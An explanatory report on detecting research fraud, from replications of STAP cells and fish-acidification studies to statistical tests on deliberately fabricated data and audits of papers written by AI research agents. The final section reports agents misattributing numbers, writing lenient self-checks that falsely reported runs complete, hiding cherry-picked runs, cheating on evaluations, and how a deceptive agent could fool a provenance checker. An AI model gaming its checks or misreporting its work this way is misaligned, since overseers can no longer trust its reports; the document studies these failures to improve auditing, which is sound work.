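Reviewers' objections can also change once they know the result. In a replication on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team couldn't get all the original cell lines and proposed similar ones, and the reviewers raised no concern. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cell lines were the reason and asked the team to label the result "inconclusive", which the team refused to do. The reviewers could have been right about the cells, but testing their explanation would have taken another experiment.

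The project selected an average of 3.6 experiments per paper. At $53,000 each, repeating them would cost about $190,000 per paper, close to the $239,381 in grants behind the median paper in Stern and colleagues' study of retractions for misconduct. The two figures come from different sets of papers, but replicating laboratory research may cost nearly as much as doing it honestly the first time. If someone invented such a paper in 100 hours at $80 an hour (both guesses), the replication would cost about 24 times as much as the fake.

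### STAP cells

In January 2014, Haruko Obokata of RIKEN and her co-authors reported in the STAP papers that stress, such as a bath in mild acid, turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. The claim was unusually easy to test, and other laboratories tried almost immediately and failed to reproduce the result. Within about five months, readers had found errors in the papers, Obokata had been found guilty of misconduct, and all the co-authors had agreed to retract the papers, Scientific American reported.

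According to Harvard Medical School, claims persisted after the retraction that the underlying science was valid and that a refined protocol would solve the problem. RIKEN let Obokata try to repeat her own work under supervision, and in December 2014 it announced that nobody had managed to produce STAP cells by the published method. *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* (2016) describes Obokata's attempt.

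In September 2015, *Failure to replicate the STAP cell phenomenon* (De Los Angeles, Ferrari and colleagues, 2015) reported attempts by seven laboratories to reproduce the result. The Japan Times' *Seven labs worldwide confirm STAP cells cannot be reproduced* (2015) counts 133 experiments in the United States, China, the Netherlands and Israel, all of which failed. One of the laboratories was at Harvard Medical School, the workplace of Charles Vacanti, who co-wrote the original papers. That made it harder to blame the failures on outsiders' lack of skill.

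These experiments refuted the recipe about as thoroughly as replication can, but they came more than a year after the misconduct finding and didn't show why the original cells had behaved like stem cells. Genetic tests of stored samples showed that the supposed STAP cells were embryonic stem cells that had got into the cultures. RIKEN's investigators couldn't establish who had put them there or whether it was deliberate.

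RIKEN's investigation cost more than the original study, and the seven laboratories' work added to that cost. If each of their 133 experiments cost even a tenth as much as a cancer replication, they spent about $700,000 testing a claim that the journal had already retracted.

### Fish in acidified water

The STAP recipe either produced stem cells or didn't. Animal behaviour varies much more, so both honest authors and fabricators have more ways to explain a failed replication.

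The oceans become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide. From about 2009, a group of researchers reported that this could seriously disrupt the behaviour of coral reef fish. In *Effects of Ocean Acidification on Learning in Coral Reef Fishes*, Ferrari, Manassa and colleagues (2012) wrote that young damselfish responded wrongly to the smell of predators at carbon dioxide levels expected later this century, but that some individuals were unaffected and species differed considerably. If so, a laboratory may find no effect because it tested unaffected individuals or a less sensitive species.

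Clark and several colleagues doubted the results. *Long-term exposure to elevated carbon dioxide does not alter activity levels* (Sundin, Amcoff and colleagues, 2017), which Clark co-wrote, reported no change in how active one species of reef fish was when it smelled signs of a predator. In January 2020, Clark and others published a much broader replication in *Nature*, which found negligible effects on several behaviours.

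Clark told Wilson that he had wanted to keep the experimenters from knowing which fish were in acidified water. This proved impossible at a small field station, because they could hear the valve releasing the carbon dioxide. The team filmed the experiments instead. A sceptic can check the fish's behaviour on video but not from a table of scores, though filming doesn't stop an experimenter from treating the fish differently.

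*Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research* (Esbaugh, 2023) describes critics' objections to parts of the replication's design. Opinion in the field nevertheless began to shift. *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme “decline effect” in the impacts of ocean acidification* (Clements, Sundin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed a decade of studies and found that the reported effects had shrunk dramatically. Clark was a co-author, so the review wasn't independent of the dispute, although it also drew on other teams' results.

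An effect can shrink without fraud, because early studies of a new subject are often small and journals prefer striking results. The critics had also reported anomalies in the raw data behind some of the early papers. In August 2022 *Science* reported that the University of Delaware had found misconduct by a marine ecologist who had co-authored some of the early acidification work. The journal retracted a 2014 paper of hers about how young corals and fish choose a reef, which wasn't about acidification. She denied the allegations. Other researchers whose work the critics questioned also denied fabricating data, and the Delaware finding doesn't establish anything about them.

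The replications cast serious doubt on the large direct effects that made the early work famous, but they don't show that acidification leaves fish behaviour unchanged. Esbaugh argues that smaller effects aren't necessarily negligible, and that evidence about how acidification affects fish physiology justifies more research. A newer damselfish study, *No effect of short‐term exposure to ocean acidification on individual‐level variation*, reports this result for exposures of four to six days. But Mitchell, Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Ocean acidification, more than warming or heatwaves, constrains shoaling behaviour*, report that acidification reduces shoaling in another fish by simplifying its habitat.

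Clark worries about doctoral students who spend three or more years trying to reproduce an invented effect. Their failures are seldom published, so the next student may start the same project.

### Choosing between reanalysis and replication

Forensic reanalysis is usually cheaper than replication when the data are available. A single cancer replication cost $53,000, while Carlisle's longest analysis took a little over 24 hours, or about $2,000 at $80 an hour. The Duke reanalysis took more than 1,500 hours, or more than $120,000 at the same rate, but it covered several papers.

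Trying reanalysis first therefore usually makes sense. A $2,000 analysis is worth doing before a $53,000 replication if it has more than about a 4% chance of making the replication unnecessary. Proof that the data are worthless is enough for a journal editor, but it doesn't establish whether the treatment works, which a doctor still needs to know.

A discrepancy found by reanalysis also needs careful interpretation. The Center for Open Science reports that when SCORE teams repeated the original analysis on the original data, they got exactly the same result for only about half of the claims, and at least approximately the same result for about three-quarters. Zimmer (2026) reports that exact matches were rarer when the team had to write its own code. Most of these discrepancies presumably come from coding errors and poor documentation. Duplicated rows or impossible values are stronger evidence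 of fabrication than a number that is slightly off.

Replication is the only way to test a suspect result when the author won't share the data, the files have disappeared, or the fabricator has simulated the data competently. It works best when the experiment is short and other laboratories can easily get the materials, as with the STAP cell experiments. It takes even less time and money when the whole experiment runs on a computer, and AI agents may be able to do much of the work.

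Some studies can't be repeated, or can't be repeated quickly or safely. A pre-election survey can't be repeated after the election, and repeating a twenty-year diet study takes another twenty years. Repeating the Duke trials would have put more patients at risk, so reanalysis was the only acceptable test there. Reanalysis is also better than replication for establishing fabrication, because it examines what the original researcher did.

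If nobody can repeat the study and the data contain no detectable flaw, doubters depend on records that other people hold, such as those of the survey company in the LaCour case.

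## Controlled experiments: fabricated data and attempts to detect it

Real fraud cases can't show how often a check misses a fabricated result, because nobody can count the fakes that went unnoticed. An experimenter can measure this by paying people to fabricate data and mixing it with genuine data. Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran two such experiments with colleagues. Earlier in his studies, he had worked as a research assistant for Diederik Stapel without suspecting him of fraud.

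### Paying psychologists to invent data

*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes how the research team invited 1,000 psychologists to fabricate the results of four studies on anchoring, the tendency for a number in a question to pull people's answers towards it. In a classic experiment, people who first considered whether African countries made up more or less than 10% of UN members estimated the true share at 25% on average. Those given 65% as the first number estimated it at 45% on average.

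In the four studies, respondents estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. For each study, the fabricator had to invent an average and a standard deviation for four groups (men and women who had seen a low or a high number), which made 32 figures across the four studies. The figures had to show an anchoring effect and no difference between the sexes. A spreadsheet ran the statistical tests as the fabricator typed and displayed a tick when the results met these requirements. Fabricators could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose fakes were hardest to detect won another $50.

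The team compared the 39 fabricated sets of results it received with 36 genuine sets from Many Labs, a project in which laboratories around the world had run the same four studies. Hartgerink couldn't prove that the Many Labs data were genuine, but the project published its files and shared the credit among many people, so nobody had much to gain by cheating.

The other experiment used more detailed data, from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. They are slower when the word and the colour disagree, as when "red" is printed in green. Each fabricator invented 100 numbers: an average response time and a standard deviation for each of 25 imaginary people, once for matching words and once for mismatched ones. Fabricators received €100, with another €100 for the three best fakes. The team compared 28 fabricated datasets with 21 genuine ones from a later Many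 Labs project. In both experiments, participants knew that the team would look for signs of fabrication but not which tests it would use.

These experiments could have measured how long it takes to fabricate a result, which is unknown in nearly every fraud case. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, planned to give participants 45 minutes to fabricate the Stroop data. The final experiment had no time limit, and participants were interviewed about their methods afterward. The planned interview questions covered software and strategy but not how long the work took, and Hartgerink's thesis doesn't report the time spent. He made the transcripts public but abandoned his planned analysis of them for lack of time, as he notes in *Understanding data fabrication* (2017). If the planned limit is a fair guide, fabricating a Stroop dataset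 took less than an hour.

### How the tests work

Hartgerink's team tried several tests, each based on a mistake that fabricators might make.

The simplest test looks for effects that are too large, as many of Stapel's were.

Another test looks for standard deviations that are too similar. The standard deviation of a sample varies by chance, with a typical error of about *σ*/√(2*n*), where *σ* is the true value and *n* is the number of people. With a true value of 25 and 15 people per group, the typical error is 25/√30, or about 4.6. Dirk Smeesters, a psychologist whose work Simonsohn investigated, reported standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 for three groups of this size. In Simonsohn's simulations, values at least this similar occurred only 1.21% of the time.

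A test of p-values can detect groups that are too alike. If men and women don't differ, the p-values from comparing them should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fabricator who underestimates chance differences will produce too many close to 1.

With the Stroop data, the team could also examine digits and relations between variables. According to Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many natural datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Last digits should usually be equally common. The test of relations uses patterns that a fabricator may not know about or may find hard to imitate. For example, people with slower average responses tend to have more variable ones.

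Hartgerink scored each test by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine dataset. This probability equals the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine datasets wrongly flagged, as the threshold for suspicion changes. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the test tends to rate genuine data as more suspicious.

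| Test | Anchoring experiment | Stroop experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.981 |
| Similarity of standard deviations | 0.26 to 0.83, depending on the version | 1.00 |
| Relations between variables | – | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| P-values | 0.50 to 0.52 | – |
| First digits | – | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Several tests combined | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.959 |

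Pairing each of the 28 fabricated Stroop datasets with each of the 21 genuine ones gives 588 pairs. A score of 0.981 means that ranking by effect size put about 577 of those pairs in the right order. Only three of the fabricated effects fell within the range of the genuine ones.

The fabricated anchoring effects were also too large. The median correlation was 0.89 in the fakes and 0.66 in the genuine data, so the number in the question explained about 79% of the variation in answers in a typical fake and 44% in a typical genuine study. In each of the four studies, more than half of the fabricated effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones.

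Digit tests failed to distinguish the fabricated data from the genuine data. Benford's law applies only to numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, but response times rarely fall below 50 milliseconds or exceed two seconds. The genuine average response times fitted the law even worse than the fabricated ones, which is why some scores were close to zero. The last digits in the fabricated data looked much like those in the genuine data.

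The test of standard deviations worked only after the team changed its assumption about variance. In the anchoring experiment, the planned analysis assumed that all the groups had the same true variance, which was unrealistic because some answers were distances in miles and others were numbers of babies. One version scored 0.26, and another flagged all 75 datasets as fabricated. The team then allowed for the differences between studies, which raised the score to 0.83. With a strict cut-off, the revised version detected 9 of the 39 fabricated datasets and flagged none of the genuine ones. It needs confirmation on new data, because the team chose it after seeing the planned analysis fail.

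### The need for genuine data

A high score means that a test is good at ranking fabricated data as more suspicious than genuine data, but it doesn't show where to draw the line between them. In the Stroop data, the test of standard deviations separated the fabricated datasets from the genuine ones perfectly, yet its p-values were 0.006 or lower for all 49 datasets. The highest p-value from the combined tests was 0.003. An investigator who applied the usual cut-off of 0.05 to either would have accused all 21 honest laboratories of fraud.

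The investigator therefore needs genuine data on the same effect for comparison. Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) recommend this comparison in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* and argue against widespread or automatic use of the tests.

This requirement changes how much work flagging takes relative to fabrication. A computer can run the tests on a new Stroop dataset in very little time, but only because 20 groups of participants at universities and another online had already done the experiment honestly. For a new drug or an original survey, there may be no comparable study, and getting one would require replicating the work.

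Published studies are a poor substitute for the Many Labs data. Journals prefer striking results, so published effects are too large on average, and fabricated effects stand out less against them.

Honest results can vary so much that a fabricated one doesn't stand out. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) cites a study in which 61 laboratories calculated the surface areas of porous materials from identical measurements. For one material, the highest answer was more than five times the lowest. A fabricator could invent almost any value in that range without arousing suspicion.

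The experiments may also make detection look easier than it is. The team first approached 80 researchers because they had published on the Stroop task, but only two agreed to take part. The other 26 fabricators came from psychology departments generally, and many may not have known how large a Stroop effect normally is. The fabricators were also paid €100, whereas a real fabricator has a career to protect and may spend much longer on the data. But the experiments tested only statistical methods, and investigators of a real case can also ask for questionnaires or telephone a survey company.

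The team estimated the normal relations from the same 21 genuine datasets that it then tested, which probably also raised the score of the test of relations a little.

A fabricator who reads about these tests can also apply them before submitting a paper. Hartgerink considered this risk and published his methods and software anyway. He argued that many people could use them to detect fakes and few would use them to cheat, and that secrecy would leave fewer people able to investigate a fabricator who had learned to evade the tests. His case for publishing is reasonable, but the scores come from fabricators who didn't know which tests to expect, and one who did know could evade detection more often.

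### Why most flags can be false

More than half of the datasets in each experiment were fake. In ordinary research the share is presumably far lower, so a larger share of the flags will fall on honest work. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged results that really are fabricated. If a fraction *π* of results are fabricated, and a test flags a fraction *s* of the fakes and a fraction *f* of the honest results, then

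positive predictive value = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Hartgerink considers a hypothetical test that detects every fabricated paper and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. He assumes that 2% of papers are fabricated, based on surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to faking data at least once. Among 1,000 papers, the test would flag all 20 fabricated ones and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 29% of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

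He then says that about one in three detections would be false, which reverses the proportions. About three in ten would be correct and seven in ten false, even though the test detects every fake.

The result depends heavily on the share of papers that are fabricated, which nobody knows. In a Dutch survey of 6,813 researchers, an estimated 8% admitted to fabricating or falsifying data at least once between 2017 and 2020, according to Dark Daily, a trade news site that cites *Nature*'s coverage. But a researcher who did this once may also have published many honest papers. If those 8% each faked one paper in ten, and all researchers published equally often, 0.8% of papers would be fabricated.

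| Share of papers fabricated | Fakes flagged per 1,000 papers | Honest papers flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 8% | 80 | 46 | 63% |
| 40% | 400 | 30 | 93% |

The last row might describe papers by someone already under investigation, where a flag means much more.

A screen can save work even if about seven in ten of the papers it flags are not fake. Suppose it takes 24 hours to determine from the raw data whether a paper is fake, about as long as Carlisle's longest analysis. Checking all 1,000 papers would take 24,000 hours, or 1,200 for each fake found. Checking only the 69 flagged papers would take 1,656 hours, or about 83 for each fake.

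No test in these experiments has been shown to perform that well outside them. The better version of the standard-deviation test caught 23% of the anchoring fakes. At that rate, it would find between four and five of the 20 fakes. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of honest papers, about 9% of the papers it flagged would be fake, and each fake found would take about 280 hours of checking. It flagged none of the 36 genuine datasets, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag none of them 16% of the time by chance.

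If 2% of papers are fabricated, even a test that catches every fake can wrongly flag no more than about one honest paper in 440 if its positive predictive value is to rise to 90%. Showing with 95% confidence that a test's false-alarm rate is this low would take about 1,300 genuine datasets with no false alarms. Hartgerink's team had 36 genuine datasets for one experiment and 21 for the other.

Large-scale screening multiplies false alarms. Hartgerink and colleagues originally planned to screen about 30,000 psychology articles semi-automatically for anomalies and check the flagged ones by hand. At the rates in the worked example, that would produce 1,470 false flags. Hartgerink objects on similar grounds to Carlisle's screening of about 5,000 clinical trials. Carlisle's p-value method had helped to expose one fraudulent anaesthetist, but that success doesn't show how often the method would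 flag honest trials. Hartgerink's own related p-value test did no better than chance, though he thinks such tests may still work on patterns across several papers, as they did with Stapel.

He recommends using the better tests only to decide which data deserve a closer look. A researcher who doesn't know the earlier result should then examine those data, because someone who expects fraud may mistake innocent oddities for it.

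### GRIM and papers retracted for fraud

The GRIM test, which would catch the impossible average in the invented sleep study, doesn't need genuine data for comparison. Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. If the answers add up to 145, the average is 5.18, and if they add up to 146, it is 5.21, so 28 such answers can't average 5.19.

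If *n* is below 100 and the average for *n* people is reported to two decimals, only *n* of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur. A randomly invented average for 28 people has a 72% chance of failing the test. For 90 people the chance is 10%, and for 100 or more it is zero.

GRIM misses many other fakes. It can't detect fabrication in continuous measurements such as distances or response times, so Hartgerink couldn't use it in either experiment. It is also weaker on questionnaires with several items. If each of the 28 people answered ten questions and the paper reports the average over all of them, the average comes from 280 whole numbers and any two-decimal value is possible. An average correctly calculated from a spreadsheet of whole numbers will also pass, even if the fabricator made up the rows or copied them from another study. Stapel's altered data files would therefore have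 produced possible averages.

In *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) tried such tests on real fraud by comparing retracted psychology articles with legitimate ones. Effect size again worked quite well, because effects were noticeably larger in the retracted articles. GRIM, GRIMMER (which extends GRIM to standard deviations) and a p-value test did no better than chance.

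The averages that GRIM flags are arithmetically impossible, but they turned out to be a poor guide to which articles were fraudulent. Crone's result suggests that for psychology articles the likelihood ratio is much closer to 1 than to the 16 of the invented sleep study. Honest authors can report impossible averages because of typing and rounding errors, and many fabricators report possible ones because they calculate them from an invented spreadsheet.

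Effect size may be a weaker sign of fabrication than it appears, because Crone could study only frauds that somebody had caught, and their large effects may have helped expose them. Hartgerink also found exaggerated effects in his experiments, which avoid this bias because he knew about every fake. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that careless or uninformed fabricators exaggerate, but they give little reason to expect the same of someone who knows the field and chooses a modest effect.

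### Images and datasets made with AI

Generative AI can supply some of the skill that Hartgerink's fabricators lacked. Reeves-McLaren describes research, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2025, in which Davydiuk and colleagues used commercially available tools to make convincing fake microscope images in under an hour. The images imitated three common kinds of microscopy used to study very small structures. In a blind survey, 250 scientists correctly told real images from AI-generated ones only 40% to 51% of the time.

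If half of the images were real, guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A scientist with that accuracy is as likely to call a real image fake as to call a fake image fake, so the verdict "this looks fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's opinion. The tiny cost ratio for this kind of flagging is therefore misleading, because the few seconds spent looking at an image produce no useful evidence.

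Survey participants judged images in isolation. A reviewer of a real paper can also compare an image with the other results, look for duplicates or ask for the original file. Even so, reviewers often miss fabrications made without AI. Reeves-McLaren notes that about 800 fabricated crystallography papers from one paper mill passed peer review at several major publishers.

A table of patient data can be checked in more ways than a single image. In 2023 three Italian eye specialists, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare, reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to create a fake dataset comparing two operations. *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine it. They found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, and that measurements of eyesight before surgery were unrelated to those afterwards. Missing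 relations between variables had also helped to expose the fabricated Stroop data. But AI systems have improved greatly since GPT-4, so we can't infer much from this case about the fakes that current ones could produce.

Software can help checkers too, because it can examine far more data than people have time to read, but it also raises false alarms. Reeves-McLaren screened 840 published structures of the simplest crystal type with an automated chemical check, and only 50.8% passed. The failures had causes such as inadequate parameters in the check and samples that contained more than one material. If 2% of such structures were fabricated and the check caught all of them, about 4% of the structures it flagged would be fabricated.

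In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often gave fabricated AI-written papers scores high enough for acceptance, even after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

Reeves-McLaren proposes requiring the raw files that instruments produce. The processed result of an X-ray diffraction experiment may be just two columns of numbers, which an AI system can invent in minutes. The raw file from a large research facility also records the energy of the beam, the state of the detector, the shape of the apparatus and the time of each measurement. These details have to agree with one another and with the instrument's setup that day, which outsiders rarely know.

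This fits Carlisle's finding that false data were far easier to see in patient spreadsheets than in the papers. But nobody in the microscopy survey examined raw files, and Reeves-McLaren reports no experiment in which some people tried to fake them and others tried to detect the fakes. Files from an ordinary laboratory instrument are simpler, and they stay with the researcher, who may have a reason to alter them.

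## Audits of research papers written by AI agents

An AI research agent that runs all its experiments on a computer can release every record behind its paper, including the code, logs and result files. An outsider can then trace a reported number to the run that produced it, which readers of a human laboratory's paper can rarely do. Most of the evidence on how much such records help comes from one set of 135 papers.

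### How an AI judge graded 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected fifteen open research problems from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each problem was a follow-up to one of the scientist's papers, and as far as the scientist knew, nobody had published that follow-up. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent could attempt them with computing alone. Nine AI agents each attempted all fifteen. For each problem, they received the original paper, its code and data, detailed instructions and unlimited time, and had to submit a paper with their code and logs.

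An open problem has no answer key, so the scientists specified conditions that a good submission had to meet. An AI system turned these conditions into lists of specific questions, which the scientists edited. Some questions concern integrity, such as whether the paper's numbers match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. Others concern whether the submission is complete and meets the scientist's standard.

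The judge was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine competing agents. It could inspect the whole submission, and it answered every question four times. A submission passed a question if at least three answers were favourable, and it passed the integrity check only if it passed every integrity question. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed this check: 11 of Astra's 15, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol (an earlier OpenAI model) and 4 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No submission met all the conditions.

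Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the judge's published verdicts and counted 2,376 on integrity questions, or about 18 per submission. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a judge that wrongly failed 1% of questions, independently of one another, would fail about one in six faultless submissions. Such errors can't account for most of the 114 failures, though, because only 31 submissions would have passed even if the pass mark had been 90% of the questions.

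The choice of judge makes a larger difference. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same questions, it passed 12, while Astra had passed 6 of them. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work, so Astra's good marks for those agents probably aren't due to favouritism. But nobody has worked out which judge was right where they disagreed.

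The scientists' reviews don't settle this. The scientists agreed with the judge on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal, but Lee and colleagues had asked them to comment on the papers as scientific work, not to compare the numbers with the files.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The judge seldom found blatant cheating. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the code matched the paper and 38% of those about whether the numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those about results typed directly into the code. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

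To find out where unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After setting aside 45 that weren't results, they traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right entry in the agent's files. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and 6 had no source there. Both labellers belonged to the research team, but they worked separately and gave the same label to 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined.

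One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but its files recorded that score for the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. Another agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Others reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had a match somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81% after adjusting for how they had drawn the sample. They concluded that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom report numbers that have no source.

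The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the files contain so many values that an invented number would usually match one too. When the team deliberately made wrong numbers by slightly changing the last digits of reported ones, 88% of them still appeared somewhere in the files. So if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about the same share might have matched. Some matches are hard to explain by chance, such as the 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, and the team describes only a few as coming from unrelated lines such as a timer. Misattribution therefore probably explains many of the errors, but the study doesn't reliably show how many numbers were misattributed and how many were invented.

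Merely searching the files for a value is a poor check, because the search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

### Looking for the right source

The team's own checker also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. Suppose an AI agent analysed the invented sleep study and reported a mean sleep rating of 3.25 for the supplement group.

1. The checker searches the result files for values that round to 3.25.
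2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (mean, sleep, rating, supplement, group) with the words that label each match. An entry labelled "results, supplement, mean, rating" shares three of them.
3. It scores each match as *k* / √(*u* × *w*), where *k* is the number of shared words, *u* is the number of different words in the two lists together and *w* is the number of words around the claim. Here the score is 3 / √(6 × 5), or 0.55.
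4. It repeats the search for ten nearby values between 3.15 and 3.35. It certifies 3.25 only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten.

The last step protects against coincidental matches. It cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. But the checker can still confuse two closely related results. If 3.25 were really the placebo group's mean, the entry would share two words with the claim and score 2 / √(7 × 5), or 0.34, well above the threshold.

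The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the labellers had traced 78 of those 85 (92%). The team set the thresholds before anyone labelled a result, so it couldn't have tuned them to fit the labels.

However, the checker covers only about 23% of claims. In the labelled sample, people had traced 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified, so an editor who rejected every uncertified number would lose 80 good numbers to catch 46 bad ones. The checker left 87% of the unsupported numbers uncertified, but also 51% of the traceable ones. A number's odds of being unsupported therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.7 when the checker fails to certify it, which is far too weak to count as a refutation. The checker often misses a good number because a sentence reports several results at once or a log labels its values vaguely.

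The team showed an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same passages and closest matches that the labellers had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable results, more than the checker did, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. In the part of the sample that the team hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers accepted by both the model and the checker were traceable. An auditor could therefore accept the numbers that the checker certifies and use an AI model to decide which of the rest a person should look at first.

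Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 submissions, leaving out mainly those with very large files:

| Agent | Submissions passing the judge's integrity check (of 15) | Average share of numbers the checker certified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9% |
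| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did fairly well with the judge but poorly with the checker, possibly because the judge answered only two or three questions about traceable numbers per submission, while the average paper contained 147 numerical claims. The model may report its headline results correctly but make more mistakes in the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of the model's numbers to test it.

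### Misreporting and deception

None of these results establishes that an agent meant to deceive. Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing submissions "not honest", but the integrity questions cover whether a paper matches its files, not whether the agent had any internal representation of a mismatch.

One of the failures produced a false report without any sign of intent to deceive. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, planned to test four methods under two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these methods under only one. It then wrote a completeness check that used the launch program's list of experiments instead of the plan. The check reported all 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

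Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much more accurate reporting. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The original authors graded the resulting papers and rejected both, saying the data were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

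But the papers seem to have been honest. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw record of the model's output, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them as contrary evidence came in. In five cases a subagent, to which the main agent had delegated part of the work, made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught all five before they reached a paper. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

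Yet Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all fifteen of its submissions to *Into the Unknown*. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, which may have prevented some errors. They also looked for misrepresentation that made the results more attractive, whereas the benchmark's judge failed a paper for any mismatch with its code. And two papers are too few to show how often the model misreports.

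An older, widely circulated figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on 201 machine-learning research tasks. It reported that coding agents frequently produced fabricated or invalid experimental results, "e.g., in 80% of the cases". The figure combines fabricated and invalid results, and it describes the agents of 2025. In *Into the Unknown*, the overall failure rate was 84%, but the best agent failed only 4 times out of 15. The two benchmarks apply different criteria, so comparing their rates doesn't directly measure progress.

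InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI, provides stronger evidence of awareness. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the effect of this selection. A provenance check could certify every number in such a paper, because each one came from the run the paper attributes it to.

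A paper can also make a plainly false claim even when its numbers are traceable. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which the AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana, tried to reduce the computing needed to train a neural network. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computing. The system's paper still claimed improved training efficiency. A reader can refute that claim in a minute, without any logs, by comparing it with the measurements.

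The provenance checker takes the agent's own result files as the truth, so a deceptive agent could probably get an invented mean certified by writing it into a clearly labelled file. An AI judge might detect that no code had produced the number, but neither Lee's team nor Alfaqeeh's planted invented result files to measure how many their checks would miss. The low rate of blatant cheating may therefore mean that agents seldom cheat, or that the judge misses most of it.

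Undetected cheating can greatly distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published a post on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours, about 24 times as long, if it counted cheating as success. An evaluator who had missed the cheating would have reported the higher figure. METR considers neither figure robust.

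### What an audit costs

The agents ran for a total of 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and the judge took 63 hours to evaluate them. That is about 14 hours to produce each paper and 28 minutes to judge it. Checking took about 3% as long as producing, which fits the usual assumption that checking is easier.

That comparison is with agents that mostly did run experiments. Nobody measured how long an agent would need to write a paper around invented results. If it needed 30 minutes (a guess), evaluating the paper would take about as long as fabricating it. Evaluation is faster than real research, but the gap shrinks as agents get faster. Astra's median run lasted only 1.3 hours, so a 28-minute evaluation would take about a third as long.

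The 63 hours also exclude the work of the scientists, who proposed the problems and made 112 edits to the instructions and questions. Nine agents attempted each problem, so the work on each problem was shared across nine papers. An editor with a single AI-written paper would have to decide what to ask before an AI judge could start.

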